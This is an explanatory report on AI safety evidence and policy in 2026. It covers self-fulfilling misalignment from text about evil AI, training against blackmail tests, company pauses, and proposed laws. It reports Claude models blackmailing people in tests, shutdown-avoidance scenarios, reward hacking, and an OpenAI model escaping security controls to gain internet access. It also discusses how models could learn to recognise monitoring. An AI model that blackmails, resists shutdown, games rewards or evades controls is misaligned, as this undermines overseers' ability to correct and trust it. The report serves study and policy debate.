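There is better evidence for safety scores, which companies want to keep low. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on thousands of scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike those scenarios, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. They consider the approach risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The blackmail score then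 gives false assurance, because anyone who looked only at that score would think the problem was solved.

Their better method used training material that differed from the test. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and never put the model itself in one. This matched direct training on the blackmail test and two similar ones while using about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader check. A published test therefore remains useful as long as developers do not train on it.

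### When accounts of bad AI become training data

Publication could also cause the behaviour it describes. A language model learns to predict text, including much text about AI. When a developer tells the model it is an AI assistant, it may predict what an AI would do in the stories and reports it was trained on. If those often describe AIs that lie and seize power, the model may do the same. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

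Anthropic partly blames this effect for the blackmail. *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026) quotes the company as tracing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues think that the safety training did not cover such situations, so the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. In a related sabotage test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a different name, which fits this explanation. The reports about blackmail cannot have taught these models to blackmail, because Anthropic had finished pretraining them before it published its study of the problem.

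Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by varying the text about AI in models' pretraining data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they used keyword lists to remove most text about AI, including stories about hostile machines such as HAL 9000, which cut the main training text by 9.3%. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, about AI systems facing a choice. The AI chose the harmful action in one model's documents and the proper action in the other's.

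The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them harmful. The harmful action would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or pursue some other aim of its own. The artificial documents covered situations from 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations. Before any later safety training, the models chose the harmful action at the following rates.

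| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the harmful action 50% of the time, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for behaving well. The accounts of misbehaving AI removed that preference without creating a clear preference for harm, and they had no effect on the textbook questions. The accounts of well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to those questions.

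The result for the filtered model is stronger evidence that existing text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed product news and science fiction along with safety research, so the experiment does not show which of these caused the harm. The added accounts of misbehaving AI came to about 5.5 billion tokens, roughly as much as 200,000 reports of 20,000 words each. One more paper about blackmail is tiny by comparison, though nobody knows how little text would be enough to affect a large model.

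### What survives later training

After pretraining, developers train models on example conversations and on comparisons between better and worse answers before releasing them. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same later training and then told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the questions with matching documents, the ordinary model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

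The model trained on extra accounts of misbehaving AI ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help later training target that behaviour. But when they added such accounts only near the end of pretraining, the harm persisted.

The good accounts also worked when added late. When the researchers added them only at the very end of pretraining, the model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time after later training, compared with 13.2% when they had spread ten times as much artificial text over all of pretraining. A company could therefore add them to an existing model's training without starting again. Adding them lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

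The experiment has serious limits. It had models choose between two written answers, which is very different from working for hours with access to real computers. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per version, and did not use the reasoning training that leading companies now rely on. The good accounts also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave more generally.

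OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a model similar to its o4-mini, using 230,000 of the same documents. It then added reasoning training but left out safety training, to isolate the effect of the documents. The models still differed in the expected direction on the original questions, but by less. On more realistic tests, the differences between models trained on good and bad accounts mostly disappeared. In conversations, both models behaved at least as well as the one given no extra documents, perhaps because both kinds of document drew attention to alignment. On tests of independent work, the three versions were indistinguishable on average.

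Anthropic's results are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. The stories did not mention blackmail, but the best mixture cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through further training.

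These results do not contradict OpenAI's, because the documents were different and Anthropic's further training also rewarded harmless behaviour. Good accounts may work best when later training rewards the same behaviour. Both companies tested their own models, so an outside group should try both sets of documents on the same large model.

### Whether researchers should keep quiet

Developers choose their training data, so they can protect their models without asking anyone to stop publishing. The simplest remedy is to filter out text about misbehaving AI. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, this helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well. Filtering also removes information a model may need to recognise dangers, and makes it a poor assistant to safety researchers. Choosing what to remove is also difficult. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen and Bruce W. (2026) tried to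 predict which examples in the later training data would cause misalignment. Models trained without the examples they identified mostly did better on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

Developers can also add text that changes what a model infers from bad behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, went on to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers added documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad, this wider misbehaviour disappeared. The models could still have learned to cheat, so developers would also have to fix the tasks that reward it.

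Ceasing to publish this evidence would be a poor substitute for these remedies. Novelists and journalists would keep writing about dangerous machines, and the existing stories would remain online. Developers and governments would lose evidence they need to notice a failure, in exchange for an effect that has so far been small or absent in realistic tests. The good examples that helped most in Tice and colleagues' experiment often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so writing such examples also requires people to describe what could go wrong.

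The case for withholding details of how developers monitor their models is stronger, because a model trained on them might recognise when someone is checking its reasoning. Tice and colleagues think developers may need to filter such text. Researchers can publish their findings without the full test materials, or mark those files so that developers can exclude them from training data. A careless developer may ignore the marks, so researchers should send the most sensitive material directly to the people who need it.

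## AI companies delaying their own models

An AI company can delay its own model without waiting for a law or a treaty, though the delay costs it money. Since 2023, companies have promised to hold models back under certain conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI held back several models in 2026, the same year Anthropic withdrew its promise.

### Promises to pause

In September 2023 AI companies began to publish safety policies, which describe how they will test their models for severe risks and what they will do if they find any. Anthropic's policy sorted models into safety levels, modeled on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. As Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) explains, a model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon. If a model reached that level before the right protections were ready, Anthropic had to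 weaken it or postpone its release.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Four more companies joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published policies.

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Amodei postponed the release, although competitors were about to release their own models and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it.

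Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes how the company replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones in October 2024. SaferAI, a group that grades companies' risk management, then cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. It now publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding and regular risk reports, which outside experts sometimes review. Under the new policy, it would delay a dangerous model only while it had a significant lead.

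This condition fits the min(d, L) rule, since waiting longer than the lead gains nothing. But Anthropic judges the size of its own lead, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to understate it. In June 2026, Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* set a stricter condition. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. That autumn, Anthropic went beyond this condition by delaying a model without waiting for competitors to pause.

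### The delays of 2026

| Company | What it held back | When and for how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Claude Mythos | February to June | Risk of misuse, mainly for hacking |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same |
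| OpenAI | Most work with its most capable models that involved tools | From late September, with no end date | A model got unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported on 28 September, with no new date | Unauthorised behaviour in tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to at least January 2027 | Security of model weights, and alignment |
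| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced on 30 November, until it detects misuse better | Risk of misuse |

OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra*. The first affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and a scoring system rewards its successes. The September pause was broader, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) connects it to a model that got around security controls. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. So OpenAI mostly slowed down after something went wrong, whereas Amodei presents Anthropic's pretraining delay as a precaution that no incident prompted.

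Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use the model internally. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a more capable model it did not plan to release. If the fear is that AI systems will soon build their own successors, a model used inside the company may be more dangerous than one on sale. Postponing pretraining goes further because it delays the creation of the new model, but the company can still improve the models it already has.

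The companies also kept selling new products. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how the company limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month and updated its two most advanced models on 9 November.

Anthropic is using the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect model weights, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Fortune (2026) reported that about 150 product engineers had already moved to security work, starting in April.

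### The 14-day wait

In November Anthropic also introduced a rule for its own research. After training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a much longer wait from all frontier developers.

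The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps to build the next. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares such a wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is apt because the wait has a larger effect when the cycle is faster. A two-week wait lengthens the cycle by at most 17% if a company produces a better model every 12 weeks, but would double it if automation shortened the cycle to two weeks. Today the effect is probably well below 17%, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

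The exemption for safety work is hard to enforce. For example, researchers might use the new model to find out why an older one makes mistakes in long computer programs. That could be safety work, but it could also lead to a model that programs better. The delay does little if staff can label such projects as safety work, and Anthropic itself decides whether the label is right.

### What six weeks is worth

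One way to measure the delay is by task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's June report put the doubling time at about four months (122 days), according to Fudan University's summary. At that rate, task length grows by about 27% in six weeks (2^(42/122) ≈ 1.27). For example, a developer that made no progress for six weeks would have a model that manages ten-hour tasks, when it could have had one that manages tasks of almost 13 hours.

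The figure may be too low for Anthropic. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If task length therefore now doubles every two months, it would grow by about 61% in six weeks. However, Anthropic postponed only one stage of work on one model, and it may recover some of the time later.

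When one AI company pauses, the world gains time equal to the length of the pause or the company's lead over its nearest rival, whichever is shorter. In a passage reproduced by *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The world gains the full six weeks only if Anthropic leads its nearest rival by at least that much, and gains nothing if a rival is already level or ahead.

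As long as one American company continues at full speed, China's position doesn't affect how much time a delay gains. If all the American companies stopped together, they could gain between 26 and 52 weeks before a Chinese developer caught up. The gain may be smaller, because some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months.

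One company's pause can make another's more effective even if they happen at different times. Suppose a six-week pause in the autumn put OpenAI ten weeks behind Anthropic instead of four. If Anthropic then delayed by six weeks, the world would gain six weeks rather than four. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thought safety problems had in fact slowed OpenAI by about this much. That would leave Google as the rival that matters most.

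### Google's releases during the delay

Google brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In late October, *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the second, Gemini 4 Carbon, had taken first place in a widely used ranking, although outsiders could not yet use the model. Google claimed that the last, Gemini 4 Neon, came first in a ranking of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

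Google did not visibly slow down while Anthropic waited, but these releases are not evidence that it sped up because of Anthropic's delay. Anthropic first disclosed the delay on 26 October, when at least one of the four Google models was already out. Training a frontier model can take weeks or months, so Google had probably started work on most or all of the four before it could have known about the delay. If so, it would have released the same models even if Anthropic had kept to its schedule.

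Evidence of displacement would include Google bringing forward a training run after learning of the delay, or customers leaving Anthropic because its next model was late. Customers could leave quickly, since models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its prospectus. But they had little reason to leave in November, because Anthropic was still releasing updates. Any commercial effect should appear in 2027, when the postponed model would otherwise have gone on sale.

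### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic has seen the original November date or will see the training run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough to continue. A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, suspected that the company might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause announced so publicly.

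Anthropic's share-sale prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives some support to the company's account. Anthropic filed it with the American financial regulator on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had delayed pretraining to better protect its model weights from theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A listed company also takes a legal risk if its chief executive misleads investors in an essay.

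The prospectus passage gave theft as the only reason for the delay, and Amodei's essay added alignment. Anthropic may have left alignment out because the passage was about security, or it may have added that reason later. The prospectus shows that Anthropic did not invent the delay for publicity after its shares began trading on 19 November, but it does not show that the run would otherwise have started on time.

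An embedded evaluator could do better. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors such as METR lasting access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and assess the alignment of training methods as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator would need the original schedule and records of what the chips were doing to confirm a delay, and a log of every project that used the new model to confirm the 14-day wait.

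Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. METR had already worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast its models were improving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed employees. But before the report on that visit appeared, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Tech Trenches found nothing in Amodei's second essay about anyone checking the 14-day wait or publishing a log. No evaluator has publicly confirmed either of Anthropic's voluntary restraints.

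### Why companies may not be free to agree

Anthropic's delay would be more useful if every rival matched it, but the companies might break the law by agreeing to do so. Amodei writes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The likely obstacle is competition law, such as the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids competitors in the United States to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to train new models before March, their customers would have to use older models for longer, and none of the three would have to worry about losing customers to the others, which is what the law is meant to prevent.

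Good intentions may not protect AI companies from competition law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court did not accept safety as an excuse for ending competition. No court has decided a case about an agreement to slow down AI, so the companies' lawyers can only reason from cases like this one.

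Competition law allows each company to slow down by itself. Companies may also petition the government together for a rule that binds all of them, as employees of several companies did in *Pacing the Frontier*. Sharing methods for testing models is probably safer legally than agreeing on release dates. A public promise to pause if others do is riskier, because a regulator could read it as an invitation to make a deal. The government can remove this risk by requiring a delay or approving an agreement. Under the Defense Production Act, for example, it can approve some voluntary agreements for national defence, which protects the companies from competition lawsuits.

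### Too short, self-serving or harmful

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Six weeks is only 6 to 12% of that. In September, after the summer pauses, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune that he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across all frontier companies, and that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

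RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic with a rough calculation that assumes an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a less careful rival does. If Anthropic stops alone and the rival takes its place, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points. On these numbers, Anthropic should ask everyone to slow down but should not stop by itself. The argument depends on Anthropic being the more careful company, which every company is inclined to believe about itself. It also doesn't show that Anthropic must either race or stop completely, since Anthropic can still delay for as long as its lead lasts.

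The accusation that Anthropic acted out of self-interest is based mainly on timing. Tech Trenches lists the company's warnings beside its product launches and financing, and notes that the November essay appeared 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. But funds that track a major share index had to buy Anthropic's stock at the close of trading that day, and investors had known about the delay since October. The rise is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic profited from announcing the delay. Anthropic also released models so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have fallen near a launch.

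The restricted release of Mythos is harder to judge. Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the restriction could benefit Anthropic in the long run. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead by holding Mythos back. Both may be true, since a company can lose sales now and gain a reputation that helps it later. The restriction also provided less protection than it seemed to, because an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

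Amodei cited Mythos in a dispute with Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, who had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic, including its abandoned promise to pause and its deals for $500 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that several of Anthropic's choices were expensive, but thinks circumstances forced some of them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. A six-week delay does not change that plan, and the company has a strong financial reason to make up the time.

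Other critics think delays do harm because they let someone else take the lead. Freedom Bunker quotes one reaction that said Google might be on the way to recursive self-improvement while Amodei was asking the government to stop it. An analyst called ChrisGPT had made the same point in August, telling Axios that Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if the others slowed down and it did not.

Amodei answers that one company's restraint spreads to others. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that although it works better when Anthropic is ahead, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby encourages its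 rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He also considers even Anthropic's safety far from adequate.

The evidence for Amodei's answer is mixed so far. OpenAI quickly promised to match the embedded evaluators, which slow a company down only a little. On the day of Anthropic's November announcement, OpenAI published an essay asking every frontier company to promise never to build a superintelligence it could not control, but the essay set no threshold or timetable. OpenAI's pauses had followed failures in its own systems, so they don't show that Anthropic's example worked. It would be much better evidence if Google or OpenAI now postponed a training run without an incident forcing it to.

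## Laws that limit or slow AI development

A law can make every frontier developer in a country slow down at once, without any of them having to trust its rivals or worry about competition law. The main laws on frontier AI require companies to test their models and report on them, but don't limit how capable the models can be. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits on development itself, and campaigners want much stricter ones.

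### What the existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025. The law presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and protect it against theft. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and give state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties.

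| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

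Other state laws regulate how people use AI. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers.

None of these laws caps a model's capability or the size of a training run. Reporting duties make a company disclose what it is doing, and audit duties let an outsider check, but neither requires the company to stop. California's law, however, makes a company keep the promises in its safety framework. If the framework commits the company to holding back a dangerous model, releasing that model breaks the law. But the company can change the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

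The European Commission has the stronger power to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine one that refuses. That could stop a particular model from being sold in Europe, but it does not control how fast the whole industry develops AI.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but it was dropped from the final law during negotiations with the governor.

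The leading bill in Congress would not add a limit either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced in July 2026. The bill covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and it deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

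### A waiting period and a movable ceiling

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles in Amodei's November essay for a federal law that would apply only to frontier companies. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they begin to train it, begin to use it internally, or release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model, and regulators could block its training or use if the risk was unacceptable. Every company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The other two principles are a waiting period and capability thresholds.

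The waiting period would work like Anthropic's own 14-day rule, with the same exemption for safety work, but would initially last 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen it.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, projects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in place throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians with wide uncertainty. By the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay gains only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

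The later delay is probably longer because a wait matters more as research speeds up. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could therefore release a series of upgrades, none significant by itself, and use each one immediately. To prevent this, the agency would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed the wait.

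Amodei's capability thresholds would stop a company from training or deploying a more capable model until its safety and security had improved enough. He prefers them to limits on computing power but doesn't say where they should be set. Lifland objects that the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle such cases without disputed judgement calls. He would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can decide whether a model is safe, but a company might still make faster progress with the chips it is allowed.

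OpenAI also proposed thresholds, first in an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and then in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They want a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and the ceiling could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models are doing.

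OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If the model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the correct next tokens, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

A ceiling based on this number would be easy to get around. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports Pachocki's admission that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay below the ceiling in pretraining, then make the model much more capable by teaching it to reason. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how a model compares with people. In 2022 Shlegeris and colleagues found that even small language models predicted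 the next token better than humans did, though those models were not superintelligent.

*OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki gave neither an initial limit nor a starting date, although he warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. OpenAI also has not specified what role governments would have. If the companies enforced the ceiling by agreement among themselves, they would again face the competition-law problem.

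### An off switch or an immediate pause

MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt, wants governments to build an "off switch" for AI development. MIRI's *Summary* of its AI governance research defines this as the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and check that nobody has restarted them. Governments would monitor advanced chips, restrict the publication of methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed for superintelligence, and steer key researchers towards safer work. MIRI expects governments would then have to use the switch to impose a long halt, though narrow AI systems for medicine and biology could continue.

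Governments can start building an off switch for AI development before they agree on a halt. *Pacing the Frontier* similarly calls for tools for a slowdown before anyone decides to slow down. MIRI admits that an off switch would concentrate power over AI, but thinks the risk of tyranny is relatively low if countries build it together. A halt that covered every country would also keep development from moving elsewhere, apart from secret projects. Monitoring a halt will become harder if more companies learn to make advanced chips.

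Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without falling behind. He thinks a domestic slowdown is not enough, because making the risk very small requires many years, far longer than the US lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would miss its benefits.

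The main risk in Lifland's plan is that negotiations could outlast the US lead. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons took two and a half years. If the lead is six to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, talks that long would use it up before there was a treaty, unless China also paused during them. The United States could set a deadline for resuming work, but then China could wait for it.

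Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei's essay: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute campaign for similar prohibitions. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have far more money and access, argue for limits that would let them keep developing AI.

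### The jump when a cap ends

Published growth rates give a rough idea of the possible overhang after a temporary cap. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power of the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that better algorithms made the same computing power go about three times as far each year. If training runs grow fivefold, a developer could train a model after a one-year cap with up to 15 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the last model trained before the cap. For comparison, OpenAI probably used about 70 times as much computing power for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.

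Without the cap, developers would have reached the same level by the end of the year, but in smaller steps. Whether the cap delays dangerous models therefore depends on how much effective compute they require. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at four times today's effective compute. Developers would normally get there in about six months, so the year-long cap delays them by about six more. If the danger begins at 100 times today's level, developers reach it after about 20 months with or without the cap, but the cap leaves people with less experience of the models in between.

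This calculation assumes that the cap stops all progress in the models companies train, while chip purchases and research continue at full speed. It also assumes that the law lifts the whole cap at once and that companies can immediately use their new chips for one enormous training run. If chip purchases or research slow down too, part of the delay remains after the jump. If computing power grows by a factor of c per year during the cap and algorithms improve by a factor of a per year, the remaining delay is 12 × (1 − ln(c × a) / ln 15) months.

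| During a one-year cap | Computing power | Algorithms | Largest jump | Delay left after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else slows | 5x | 3x | 15x | None |
| Chip purchases slow | 2x | 3x | 6x | 4 months |
| Research slows | 5x | 1.5x | 7.5x | 3 months |
| Both slow | 2x | 1.5x | 3x | 7 months |

The slower rates are only illustrations. A one-year cap might hardly affect chip purchases, because companies have already signed long contracts and can use new chips to serve customers while they wait. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable.

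A cap could even speed up research, because a company that can't start a huge training run might use its chips for thousands of small experiments instead. If algorithms improved fivefold instead of threefold, the jump would be 25x, and every danger beyond that point would arrive about two months earlier than with no cap. Lifland's limit on research computing and MIRI's restrictions on publishing new methods would both address this problem.

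The design of the cap matters just as much. If the law limits only the size of training runs, developers can use better algorithms as they find them. The jump when the cap ends would then be 5x, but models would improve during the cap. Lawmakers could also lift the cap gradually. Raising it by about 25% a month would let effective compute grow at roughly its old rate of 15x a year, which would avoid a jump and preserve the full year's delay. But developers would own chips they weren't allowed to use, which would give them a growing incentive to cheat or to lobby for a faster increase.

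### Whether a pause would make AI less safe

*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the AI group EleutherAI, makes a broader case against a pause. She expected a pause to create an overhang, worsen safety research by depriving researchers of new frontier models to test ideas on, and push AI development underground or to countries with looser rules. She also thought alignment was going fairly well, because developers can inspect and adjust everything inside a neural network.

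Her argument about testing has some support. Anthropic improved its safety training after its Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests, which nobody could have run before the models existed. But researchers can still learn more from existing models. A pause would let them study one generation for longer, and a law could still allow them to train small models for experiments. The pause would hinder their research most if the dangerous behaviour appeared only in larger models.

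David Manheim, who took part in the same online debate, replied that a moratorium could be part of a lasting system of rules rather than a temporary freeze, with governments allowing work to resume when it was safe. This answers the overhang argument better than the displacement argument, which only an international agreement or effective control of chips can address. Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate on his blog, described a "surgical" pause, in which the leading companies stop when their models are close to being dangerous. That would let researchers study the most relevant models, but somebody would have to recognise when to stop.

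Belrose's optimism about alignment looks less justified than it did in 2023. OpenAI could adjust every number in its models, but they still broke into Hugging Face. Even so, a pause by one country could do harm in the ways she described.

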